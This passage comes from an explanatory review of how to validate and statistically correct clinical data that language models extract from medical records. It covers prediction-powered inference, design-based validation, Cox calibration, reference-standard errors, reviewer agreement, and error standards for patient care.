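The codes were right about autoimmune disease for 92.2% of patients, but answering "no" for everyone would have scored the same, because only 80 patients had such a disease. The codes found about a quarter of the 80. For side effects, their specificity was only 33%. Purely random errors would normally pull a hazard ratio toward 1 and would be unlikely to turn 0.93 into 1.53. The errors in the two variables were probably related, perhaps because some patients' doctors record more codes of every kind, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

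### Correcting results with a hand-labelled sample

Two methods from 2023, prediction-powered inference (PPI) and design-based supervised learning (DSL), can correct for errors even if they are differential. Both measure the model's error on a random sample that people have labelled by hand, then remove that error from the estimate for the full dataset. For the prevalence in the 1,000-patient example, the steps are:

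1. The model answers for all 1,000 patients and says "yes" for 135.
2. The researcher picks 200 patients at random, and people read their charts to find the true values. In a typical sample, the model has made 9 false positives and 2 misses.
3. The sample is a fifth of the patients, so each error in it represents five in the full dataset. That makes 45 false positives and 10 misses.
4. The corrected count is 135 − 45 + 10, or 100.

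For a regression, the researcher needs a value for each patient as well as a total. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, set out the calculation for an extracted outcome. A patient outside the sample keeps the model's answer, coded as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For a patient in the sample, the corrected value is:

model's answer + (true value − model's answer) / probability of being in the sample

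A false positive in the sample gets 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.2, or −4. That value makes no sense for one patient, but it offsets the values of 1 given to four similar patients whom nobody checked, so the five sum to the correct total of zero. The researcher then runs an ordinary regression on the corrected values.

DSL adds a first step, in which the researcher uses the hand-labelled patients to fit a small statistical model that predicts the true value from the language model's answer and other known facts, such as age. These predictions replace the language model's answers in the formula. To avoid testing the small model on its own training data, the researcher splits the sample and predicts the values in each part with a model fitted on the others.

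Researchers can use either method without knowing why the model makes mistakes. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026), both methods require only that the researcher controls how records enter the sample and that the hand labels are correct, which is a strong assumption for many clinical variables. Egami and Shin also warn that uncorrected results can be badly biased even when the model is more than 90% accurate.

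They propose an alternative that needs no hand labels and compares the answers of at least three different models. It assumes that the models make their mistakes independently, once the true value and measured features of the text are taken into account. This assumption may be hard to meet in chart abstraction if the models all read the same extracts, as they did in the Stanford breast cancer study.

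### Choosing which charts to label

The sample has to be random, or at least each record must have a known chance of selection, so the doubtful values checked in selective review are not enough on their own.

Another common shortcut is to check mostly the patients whom the model has flagged. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) explains why this gives misleading results. Suppose a team reviews all 135 flagged patients in the example but only 173 of the other 865, and finds 2 missed cases among those 173. Pooling the reviewed charts gives an apparent sensitivity of 98% (90 of 92) and an apparent specificity of 79% (171 of 216). The true figures are 90% and 95%.

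If the team chose the 173 unflagged patients at random, it can correct its figures by multiplying their results by five, because they are a fifth of all unflagged patients. This gives 10 misses and 855 correct rejections. Tang and colleagues recommend this design for uncommon conditions. Their example is an algorithm for detecting breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, with 125 to 175 chart reviews of unflagged patients for each type of recurrence.

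Even this design gives imprecise estimates when misses are very rare. Suppose the same model is applied to 10,000 patients and the condition has 1% prevalence. It misses 10 cases, all among the 9,415 unflagged patients. A random sample of 175 of their charts will include none of the 10 more than 80% of the time, and the team will then estimate a sensitivity of 100%. If the sample includes one, the estimate drops to about 63%. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a second round of reviews focused on higher-risk patients made the estimates more precise when the misses were concentrated among them, but made little difference when the risk scores were uninformative.

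The people who label the charts should also not know the outcome, if possible. In Farahat's study, judgments of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when a reader could see the salary as when it was hidden, though the evidence for this difference was only suggestive. Hiding the outcome is harder with medical charts, because later notes often reveal it.

### What the correction costs

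A corrected estimate is less precise than the raw one appears to be, because it depends on a fairly small hand-labelled sample. In a health system with 100,000 patients and the same error rates as in the example, labelling 200 charts by hand and ignoring the model would give a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points for a 10% prevalence. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* implies that PPI reduces this to 3.2 points, about the same as labelling 335 charts by hand. Using the model's answers for all 100,000 charts therefore improves precision about as much as 135 more human reviews. A more accurate model would improve it further, as would later versions of PPI, which adjust the weight given to the model's answers.

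Correction can also make a result worse. Wang and Li tested it on three collections of social-science text with three models from 2025 and 2026. In one comparison of platforms, Qwen3-32B labelled online comments as hate speech or not. The typical error in the comparisons was 3.3 percentage points with the uncorrected labels, 6.3 after PPI-style correction, 4.8 after DSL-style correction, and 5.2 with 300 human labels alone. The uncorrected labels probably had little bias, so the noise added by correction outweighed any bias it removed. A researcher could not have known that without hand labels.

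Wang and Li also made a simple change to the prompt, asking each model for the probability of every possible answer instead of only its first choice. Using these probabilities reduced the error after PPI-style correction in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21%. The gains with DSL were at most about 4%. A clinical team could use the same kind of prompt for a variable such as disease progression, which notes often leave uncertain.

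In a larger study, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 social-science labelling tasks with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Correction methods such as DSL brought false discoveries down to the expected rate but raised the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Missing a real effect can matter as much as reporting a false one in a study of a drug's harms.

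With 100 human labels and no model, the false-discovery rate was about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. For a small study, reading more charts by hand may therefore be better. Correction is most useful when the model is fairly accurate and the dataset is much larger than people could read.

### Running the same study twice

Before researchers corrected results for a model's errors, they often checked whether the errors mattered by running the same analysis on data extracted by humans and by the model. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Benedum, Sondhi and colleagues, 2023) did this at Flatiron with a database of 186,313 lung cancer patients. Each of its models was trained on between 35,710 and 211,581 labels from expert abstractors, so none was zero-shot.

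They selected patients and ran two sets of analyses, first with the abstractors' data and then with the models'. The results differed by less than 8%.

| Hazard ratio for death | Abstractors' data | Models' data |
|---|---|---|
| ROS1 gene rearrangement, unadjusted | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| ROS1 gene rearrangement, adjusted | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first result is the most informative because it is the only one in which the effect clearly differed from zero. ROS1 rearrangements are a hard test because they occur in just over 1% of these patients, but the data extracted by the language models preserved about 90% of the effect on the logarithmic scale that survival models use.

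The other two comparisons are much less informative because random errors shrink effects proportionally, so effects near zero change little. The small change from 0.91 to 0.97 removes two-thirds of the effect on the logarithmic scale, but neither value was distinguishable from 1, so this change may be due to chance.

The models did not extract dates of death, which came from a combination of sources, including official death records. The study therefore could not test what happens when a model also extracts the outcome. Benedum and colleagues advised researchers to keep correcting for bias, whether people or models collected the data.

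### Correcting a survival analysis from summary statistics

PPI and DSL require the researcher to have the hand-labelled records. Researchers who buy extracted data usually don't have them, because the supplier keeps the validation sample and provides summary figures such as sensitivity and specificity. *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (Sondhi, 2026) proposes a correction that uses such figures in the Cox model, the standard method for relating patients' characteristics to survival. Sondhi also worked on the 2023 replication and is now at Northwell Health, a health system.

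The supplier starts with the validation sample, where it knows both the true and the extracted values. For each variable, it runs a regression that predicts the true value from all the extracted values. With four variables, each regression gives four slopes, which together form a four-by-four table called the calibration matrix. If extraction were perfect, the matrix would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Nonzero numbers off the diagonal show that errors in one variable are related to another variable, for example when the model overestimates the age of patients who received a certain treatment.

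The researcher runs an ordinary Cox regression on the extracted data and then corrects the coefficients, which are the logarithms of the hazard ratios:

corrected coefficients = inverse of the transposed calibration matrix × uncorrected coefficients

For a single yes-or-no variable, the matrix is one number, PPV + NPV − 1, which is about 0.66 in the 1,000-patient example. A true hazard ratio of 2.0 would appear as roughly 1.57. Dividing the logarithm of 1.57 by 0.66 and exponentiating the result gives a value close to 2.0. The correction is approximate, and the remaining error gets smaller as extraction gets more accurate.

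Sondhi tested the method in 500 simulations, each with 1,500 patients in the study and 300 in the validation sample. The four variables had correlated errors. In the table, coverage is the percentage of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true coefficient, which should be about 95%. Extraction quality is accuracy for the yes-or-no variables and R², the share of variation explained, for the continuous ones.

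| Variable | Extraction quality | True coefficient | Uncorrected average | Corrected average | Uncorrected coverage | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous 1 | R² 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| Continuous 2 | R² 0.77 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.38 | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| Yes/no 1 | 76% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 3.8% | 94.4% |
| Yes/no 2 | 84% | −0.35 | −0.23 | −0.34 | 50.0% | 95.2% |

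The estimated effect of the yes-or-no variable with 76% accuracy shrank by about half, so a true hazard ratio of 1.65 appeared as 1.28. Its uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 3.8% of the time. The correction removed nearly all of this bias. But it made the estimate for the second continuous variable slightly worse, because errors in the different variables had happened to cancel out in that estimate and the correction added noise.

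The corrected intervals in the table allow for uncertainty in the calibration matrix, which was estimated from only 300 patients. When Sondhi treated the matrix as exact, coverage fell to between 82% and 92%.

To make all this possible, Sondhi asks suppliers to report a short list of statistics with every extracted dataset used for survival analysis.

| What the supplier reports | What the researcher uses it for |
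|---|---|
| The calibration matrix | Correcting the coefficients |
| The covariance of the errors left over from the calibration regressions, and a matrix that summarizes how the extracted values vary together | Widening the confidence intervals to allow for uncertainty in the calibration matrix |
| A single figure for the largest leftover variation | Judging whether the approximation could change the conclusion |

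Precision, recall and F1 can't replace these statistics. Sondhi shows that two extraction systems can have identical scores on all three and still bias a Cox model by different amounts. Flatiron's VALID framework, which Sondhi calls the most complete specification so far, includes replication as a validation step. But even if a supplier reproduces one survival curve, a customer's different analysis with several extracted variables could still be wrong.

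### Where the survival correction fails

The method assumes that extraction errors are non-differential, meaning that their rates don't depend on the patient's outcome. If a model misses a condition more often in patients who survive, the calibration matrix won't show it, because the supplier calculates the matrix without using outcomes. The correction could then enlarge a false association.

The correction also assumes a linear relationship between the extracted and true values, which is only approximately true for yes-or-no variables. In a second simulation, Sondhi made the errors depend nonlinearly on patients' other characteristics. Coverage for the yes-or-no variables fell to about 88% even when the nonlinearity was mild, and coverage for one continuous variable was 81% when it was severe. These intervals are too narrow, but still far better than the uncorrected ones, which contained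 the true value between 0% and 31% of the time.

Another problem is that the calibration matrix, like PPV, depends on prevalence. Suppose a supplier calculates a factor of 0.66 in a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition, and a researcher applies it to a population where 1% do and the right factor is 0.15. A true hazard ratio of 2.0 would appear as 1.11, and correcting with 0.66 would raise it only to 1.18. The validation sample therefore has to resemble the patients in the study.

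Two further limits rule out many of the most common uses of extracted data. The method does not work if the researcher selects the cohort with an extracted variable, for example by studying only patients the model identified as having a certain tumour marker. Those patients differ from those who truly have it, and the matrix describes the whole population.

The method also requires correct outcomes. Death data from official records may be nearly correct, but cancer progression is often recorded only in the notes. Sondhi explains that missed events make a Cox model's estimates less precise but do not bias them if the misses are unrelated to time and patients' characteristics. False events pull the estimated effect toward zero. Wrong dates can also cause bias by putting patients' events in the wrong order. This is a serious concern because dates were among the least accurately extracted variables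 in both registry studies.

Xie and colleagues' method corrects for errors in both the outcome and the patient characteristics, but it needs the hand-checked records themselves. It starts with the hazard ratio from patients whose charts people have reviewed. It then compares the error-prone data for those patients with the error-prone data for everyone else, and uses the difference to make the estimate more precise. If the error-prone data contain no useful information, they get a weight of zero and the result depends only on the reviewed charts.

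To test this on the immunotherapy patients, Xie and colleagues hid most of the chart reviews and tried to recover the full result. With about 15% of patients fully reviewed, their estimates were close to those from reviewing everyone. The confidence interval for autoimmune disease was 6% narrower than with the reviewed charts alone, about the same gain as reviewing 20 more charts. The researchers also compared types of immunotherapy, and they knew each patient's type accurately. The interval for that comparison was 23% narrower, about the same gain as reviewing 105 more charts. The diagnosis codes in this study were poor, and a language model that extracted the same variables more accurately should save more chart review.

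## What counts as the right answer

Statistical correction works only if people label the validation sample correctly, and accuracy scores also depend on correct labels. These labels usually come from a person reading charts, a method that "produces inconsistent results", according to *Factors Affecting Accuracy of Data Abstracted from Medical Records*.

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled evidence from papers published between 1978 and 2008. People who abstracted data from medical records got 6.57% of values wrong on average, compared with 0.29% for people who typed values from a form into a database. Error rates for abstraction ranged from 0.7% to nearly 28%. Part of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count errors, which can change the rate by a factor of two or more. The papers contained too little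 detail about the abstractors' methods for Garza and colleagues to explain the rest.

A model's score is hard to interpret because 6.6% of the reference answers are wrong. A model that answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly could score anywhere from about 88%, if it and the abstractor never err on the same record, to about 98%, if the abstractor also made every one of the model's mistakes.

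The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests describes a similar problem. When a new test agrees poorly with an imperfect standard, it may be worse than the standard or better, and no statistical method can show which. The FDA therefore wants researchers to use "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a true reference standard, and otherwise to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement". Under that rule, many of the sensitivity figures in extraction studies would be called positive percent agreement.

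### Four kinds of answer key

The simplest way to create a reference standard is single abstraction, in which one person reads each chart. The bowel disease trial at Mount Sinai used one experienced clinician. With this method, any mistake by the reader counts as an error by the model. Some mistakes are clerical. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, manual entry of 1,100 values from lung-function reports produced six errors, five of them typing mistakes, including two wrong patient numbers and two wrong test dates. The reports were neatly structured and the values were entered twice, so ordinary notes should produce more errors.

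In double abstraction, two people read each chart independently and then reconcile their differences, as the heart registry's abstractors did. This catches most slips. If each person were wrong on 6.6% of yes-or-no questions and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.4%. The real figure is probably higher, because a confusing chart can mislead both. Two people with the same training may also misread a definition in the same way, and discussion won't reveal the mistake.

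In expert adjudication, the model and an ordinary abstractor both answer every question, and experts decide only the cases where the answers differ. This saves the time of the most expensive reviewers, but nobody checks the cases where the two answers agree.

Researchers can also reuse the values in an existing registry, which gives them thousands of patients at almost no cost. Fuchs and colleagues did this for their cancer study in North Carolina. But registrars often collect records from several hospitals, so a registry value may come from a document that the model never saw. If 10% of values come from such documents, a model that reads perfectly will score about 90%. Lucky guesses can raise that score, but correctly declining to answer will be marked wrong.

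A registry is meant to record what is true of the patient, but a model can extract only what is in the documents it receives. Researchers measuring how accurately a model extracts information need reference answers based on those same documents. If they also want to know whether the resulting data are right about patients, they need to check the data against the fuller record and include errors caused by missing documents.

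### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Researchers usually check an answer key by measuring how often two reviewers agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical answers, but it can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers look for a condition in 100 records. Both say yes on 5 and no on 85, and they disagree on the other 10, with each saying yes on 5 of those. They agree on 90% of all the records, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them marked yes.

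| | Reviewer B: yes | Reviewer B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90% of records. But two people who each said yes to 10 records at random would also agree most of the time. They would both say yes on 1% of records (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 points the reviewers achieved:

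kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the condition were common, and the reviewers both said yes on 45 of 100 records and both said no on another 45, they would still agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

The low kappa reflects a real problem for anyone building a cohort. Each reviewer would select 10 patients, and only 5 would be on both lists.

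Kappa can be low for a rare condition even when reviewers make few mistakes, so some researchers add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example, the AC1 estimate of chance agreement is 18% (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and the score is 0.88, twice the kappa for the same two reviewers. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of facts that a model extracted from discharge summaries, reports AC1 beside raw agreement. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines from mental health records, also reports agreement separately for each type of answer, which is the easiest version to interpret. In the example, the other reviewer agreed with 10 of the 20 "yes" answers (50%) and 170 of the 180 "no" answers (94%).

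Similar error totals don't prove that two reviewers agree, either. In *CliniCIRCA*, human annotators found 608 timing errors in the extracted events, and a model acting as a checker found 602. But 175 of the errors the annotators found were time labels more specific than the notes justified, and the checker missed 169 of these. Its total was similar because it flagged other events instead.

Researchers also must decide how to handle unclear cases. Clinicians who checked *MIMIC-Note-Extract* could mark an item as ambiguous, and the accuracy figure leaves those items out. The FDA guidance warns that dropping unclear results will probably bias an estimate. One option it gives is to calculate the score twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. An extraction study could similarly count ambiguous items first as right and then as wrong.

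### When experts settle only the disagreements

*Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction*, the October 2026 stroke study, used both routine registry data and expert adjudication. For each procedure to remove a clot from the brain's arteries, hospital staff without formal clinical training had already recorded eight variables. The researchers scored the 22 open models against those records, and the best model, Llama 3.3-70B, matched the staff on 94.8% of entries.

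The staff had also used data tables that the models never saw, so some of their entries had no basis in the report. In other cases, the staff had left an item blank even though the report contained the answer. To limit this problem, the researchers scored the other models only on items for which Llama had given a valid answer. This removed many items that no model could have answered, but the researchers acknowledge that it also made the test depend on what Llama could do.

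They then drew 20 disagreements between Llama and the staff for each variable. Two senior stroke physicians and four medical students read the reports and voted on the right answer. The physicians' votes carried enough weight for the two to outvote all four students. The table shows the results for the seven variables with published percentages.

| Variable | Model right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|
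| Clot-dissolving drug given | 100% | 0% |
| Stroke severity score | 95% | 5% |
| Blood flow after the procedure | 90% | 5% |
| Stent in the neck artery | 80% | 20% |
| Balloon widening of the neck artery | 70% | 30% |
| Stent inside the skull | 50% | 50% |
| Balloon widening inside the skull | 5% | 95% |

According to the study's summary, the model beat the staff on seven of eight variables, but it tied on one and clearly lost on another, so it won on six at most. The comparison with medical students also comes from these disputed cases. First-year students did well on clearly documented variables but poorly on some procedures, and one student was right about balloon widening of blood vessels inside the skull only half the time.

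The percentages cover only the reports on which Llama and the staff disagreed, but they can easily be mistaken for overall accuracy. Llama and the staff gave the same answer about the clot-dissolving drug in 95.5% of the reports compared. If those shared answers were right, the staff were wrong in fewer than one report in 20, even though their score in the table is 0%. The adjudicators also worked only from the reports, so a staff member who had copied a correct value from a table could still be judged wrong.

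A high accuracy score can mean little when a procedure is rare. For balloon widening inside the skull, Llama agreed with the staff's entries on more than 94% of reports. But the staff had recorded the procedure in only 43 of the 2,416 reports, so a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them on 98%. The researchers think the model did poorly because doctors use several names for the procedure.

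Adjudicating only the disagreements also misses errors that the model and the abstractor share. Suppose they agree on 940 of 1,000 records, and experts side with the model on 45 of the other 60 and with the abstractor on 15. If every shared answer is right, the model's accuracy is 98.5% and the abstractor's is 95.5%. If 28 of the shared answers are wrong, the true figures are 95.7% and 92.7%. The model is still three points better, because shared mistakes lower both figures equally, but its error rate is nearly three times as high, at 4.3% instead of 1.5%.

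A person and a model are quite likely to make the same mistakes on medical records. An old diagnosis that doctors have copied from note to note can mislead both. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, and says researchers must also check at least some of the cases where the two methods agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, also describes resolving only the disagreements as biased and typically not recommended. The sample of agreed cases need not be large. If experts checked 100 of the 940 shared answers at random and found no errors, the error rate among all 940 would probably be below 3%.

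### Rules that nobody wrote down

Even careful reviewers need a definition of each variable, and a model can score badly because its prompt omits part of that definition. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, conclude that clear definitions and good reference answers matter more than model size. They tested 15 open models on pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. Large, medium and small general-purpose models had average scores of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.77, although the tiniest averaged 0.57. The best score varied much more between tasks, from 0.70 for Dutch reports on soft-tissue tumours to 0.95 for reports on liver tumours.

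This is good evidence that a hospital gains little by choosing a very large model for such reports. The evidence about reference answers is weaker, because Spaanderman and colleagues did not compare good and bad ones for the same task. One person labelled the liver tumour reports, and the team then revised the labels and the prompts together as they found gaps in each. This probably made both clearer, but it may also have brought the labels closer to what the prompt happened to ask for, so 0.95 could be too high.

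The study also compared six ways of prompting for each of 105 combinations of model and task, and zero-shot did best in only six of those combinations. A series of linked questions, in which each answer determines the next question, did best most often.

Definitions are hard to write because clinicians apply rules they have never had to state. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, published in September 2026, describes eight months of work with seven cancer research teams. The teams used Libretto, a program that uses a model to turn a clinician's ordinary-language description of a variable into a detailed prompt, and links each result to its source passage. The clinicians knew how to annotate complex concepts in notes themselves, but in 12 of 14 tasks they had trouble getting the model to do the same.

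All three cancer staging tasks proved difficult, because different kinds of doctors describe stage differently and a patient's stage can change over time. One clinician had expected stage to be easy. Another took the date of diagnosis from the tissue specimen or the operation, never from a doctor's note. A third taught students to infer unrecorded performance status by looking for a walking aid or a nursing home address. An abstractor trained in these conventions could produce a very consistent answer key, but a model given only the variable's name would lose points for not following conventions it was never given.

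Some tasks that the clinicians expected to be hard were easy. With little prompt revision, the model identified what had kept patients from having a colonoscopy, such as living in temporary housing. It could answer in free text instead of fitting its answer into a strict category. The researchers saw no invented facts in any of the projects.

Some barriers came from Libretto's design rather than from a missing definition. Libretto split long records into pieces and processed each one separately, so it could not count tumours described in different notes, and it once returned more than 300 results for a single patient. It also ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. A stronger model that read the whole record at once might solve some of the remaining problems in four of the tasks.

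The clinicians rarely had an answer key. One clinician checked five patients at a time, rewrote the prompt until the results looked right, and then ran it on 100 patients. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt, but it doesn't produce an accuracy figure.

### Do models fail only where experts disagree?

If experts apply different rules, some questions may have no single right answer, and even a perfect model would get a low score. Spaanderman and colleagues argue that such ambiguity often limits performance more than any weakness in the models does. Their best models came close to the agreement between human raters. On brain scan reports, for example, the best model scored 0.85 and the human raters' agreement was 0.88.

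However, agreement between raters is a lower standard than it seems. Two people who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, agree on only 82%. A model that is right on 82% would match their agreement rate while making nearly twice as many mistakes as either person. Spaanderman and colleagues' comparison has this problem because they scored the models against the answers the raters settled on.

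The results for individual variables are more informative. In the table below, a perfect score is 1, and the model listed for each disease is the one that did best across all of that disease's variables.

| Variable | Agreement between raters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Ulceration of a melanoma | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Reason for a pathology request (Dutch) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Abnormal appearance of sarcoma cells | 0.57 | 0.54 |
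| Shrinkage at the back of the brain | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Dead tissue in a sarcoma | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Revision of a melanoma report | 0.59 | 0.30 |

The ambiguity argument fits the pathology request and the appearance of sarcoma cells, where people and models both did poorly, but not brain shrinkage and dead tissue. The raters nearly always agreed on those two, and the model was clearly worse, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. So models also fail on questions that experts can answer consistently. The raters may have shared a convention that was missing from the prompt, in which case a better definition would help.

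Matheson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their heart registry study. They distinguish ambiguity in the documents, which may contradict each other, from ambiguity in the question, which may have several defensible answers even when the documents are clear. Their two abstractors agreed on about 98% of answers before discussing them. They argue that if the hardest questions had no right answer, the abstractors should have disagreed on them nearly as often as the model was wrong.

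That argument holds for the hard categories as a whole but is weaker for the worst individual questions, because the study did not record agreement by question or category. The model gave 42 wrong answers about the reason for the catheterization and the time of arrival, and the abstractors could have disagreed just as often on those two questions, since they disagreed about 84 times in total. Matheson and colleagues defined the "clinical interpretation" category as one where trained abstractors could reasonably disagree. Both abstractors also worked for the same company, and abstractors from different hospitals might have agreed less.

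The bowel disease raters agreed on only 70% of values, but much of the disagreement probably came from oversight rather than ambiguity, and better searching can reduce oversight. The raters were working quickly through hundreds of notes per patient, and two people can disagree simply because one of them missed something. In the same trial, reviewers were much more accurate when the screen showed them the model's answers and the relevant passages.

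A study could separate these explanations by recording each expert's answer to every question before any discussion. It could report the model's accuracy separately for records on which the experts agreed from the start, those on which one expert had overlooked something, and those on which they still disagreed after seeing the same passages. For questions that remain unresolved, Matheson and colleagues propose training models on the range of defensible answers instead of a single label. A registry allows only one value per field, so its managers would have to agree on a stricter definition before they could fairly count a person or a model as wrong.

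## Whether patient care needs a stricter standard than research

A hospital that extracts data from its notes for a registry could also show the same data to the doctors who treat those patients. The argument against relying on the registry's accuracy scores for this second use has four steps:

1. A study combines values from many patients, so a few wrong ones may barely change the result, and researchers can measure the errors on a sample and correct for them.
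2. A clinician acts on the value recorded for one patient.
3. Statistical correction changes the study's estimate but leaves every wrong value in the database.
4. The same error rate can therefore be acceptable in a study and unacceptable in a clinic.

In the earlier example, a researcher could recover the true prevalence even though 45 of the 135 flagged patients did not have the condition. A doctor seeing one of those 135 patients knows only that the flag has a two-in-three chance of being right.

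*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* reports errors that matter more to a clinician than to a researcher. In this 2026 study, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions about patients. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 38 cases. If these changes were evenly split between the two directions, overall accuracy would stay the same, but a clinician who happened to use the worse wording would get a wrong answer about a patient.

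The third step is hard to dispute, but the first two need some qualification. Errors that depend on the outcome can make a useless treatment look effective, and a published result may affect the care of thousands of people. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses a harm scale that moves an injury up a grade if it affects several patients instead of one.

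Clinicians also rarely have to depend on a single recorded value. They can ask a patient about smoking, repeat a blood test or phone the previous hospital, while a researcher reading the chart years later usually can't. This protection is weakest when the patient is unconscious or never knew the missing fact, such as a shadow on an old scan. The standard for care should therefore depend on what would happen if a patient's value were wrong, and on whether anyone would notice in time.

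### How small error rates add up

Doctors often read summaries that combine many facts. Suppose a summary contains 30 facts and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so about 45% of such summaries would contain at least one error.

Real errors probably cluster in difficult charts, so fewer summaries would contain an error than if errors were independent, but those that did would contain more. The average would still be 0.6 errors per summary. If errors were independent, the error rate per fact would have to fall from 2% to about 0.17% for 95% of summaries to be error-free.

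By the same calculation, people would do even worse. At the 6.57% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for human abstractors, 87% of 30-value summaries would contain at least one error. Abstracting a chart for a database is different from summarizing it for a colleague, but the calculation shows why an error-free summary is an unrealistic standard for a person or a model.

### Comparing the model with ordinary care

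Clinicians already work from incomplete records that they have little time to read, so supporters of these tools argue that the tools should be judged against current care. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency physicians are interrupted 12 to 13 times an hour. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that notes have grown 60% longer over the past decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes reviewing a single chart.

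*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study at five London hospitals that supports this argument. Physicians compared 649 discharge summaries written by clinicians and 645 written by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with the patients' full records. They scored potential harm from missing or wrong information at 3 or higher for 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries and 26.2% of the model's. For plans after discharge, the figures were 51.5% and 26.8%.

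Both sides can use this result. More than a quarter of the model's summaries had a high score for potential harm, which looks unacceptable by itself, but the clinicians' summaries did considerably worse. Although Yesil's title includes the word "trial", the study reviewed past admissions, with a median stay of only three days. Longer admissions produce more notes and may be harder to summarize.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of physician and language-model summaries from a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians scored the summaries without knowing who wrote them. The model's summaries were shorter and less complete, but the total scores did not differ. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, and they rejected nine of the model's (3.1%), which a comparison of total scores alone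 would have missed.

Golchini and colleagues tested a shorter kind of summary, the single sentence with which an emergency doctor introduces a patient. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared GPT-4o's sentences with the treating doctors' for 99 visits, again without knowing the source. The model's sentences averaged 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, and the doctors' averaged 3.40. The physicians preferred the model's sentence in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

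The physicians judged both sentences only against the notes available to the model, so a doctor could lose points for a true statement based on what the patient said that day. Golchini and colleagues also had to abandon zero-shot prompting because the model kept describing events from earlier admissions as part of the current visit. They instead added three worked examples from similar patients to each prompt.

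Summarizing cancer pathology reports may be a better use for such tools, because a patient's reports can run to dozens of pages. Northwestern University's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* describes a 2026 comparison based on 94 reports from lung cancer patients. Oncologists rated summaries from six open models as more complete than physicians' summaries, especially for the genetic findings that guide treatment. The university's account gives no figures for accuracy or risk. A more complete summary is not always more useful, because a doctor may leave out details that the next reader does not need. The team is developing an app based on one of the models, but doctors do not yet use it in clinical care.

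### Why severity matters as well as frequency

Two summaries with one error each can carry very different risks. A wrong appointment date is a nuisance, while a missing drug allergy could kill someone. Few studies make this distinction. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarization in which only one analysed the risks to patients.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) rated the potential harm of each error in summaries written by 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models summarized doctors' notes on 100 patients discharged from a San Francisco emergency department. Two emergency medicine residents checked each summary for inaccuracies (statements that contradict the note), hallucinations (statements with no basis in the note) and omissions of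 relevant facts.

| Summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| A hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| An omission | 47% | 50% |
| No error of any kind | 33% | 10% |

A senior emergency physician then rated GPT-4's errors from 0, for no potential harm, to 7, for potential death. The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher. One summary gave a patient with a migraine a diagnosis of vertigo, probably due to a stroke. Another left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke response, and a third left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye.

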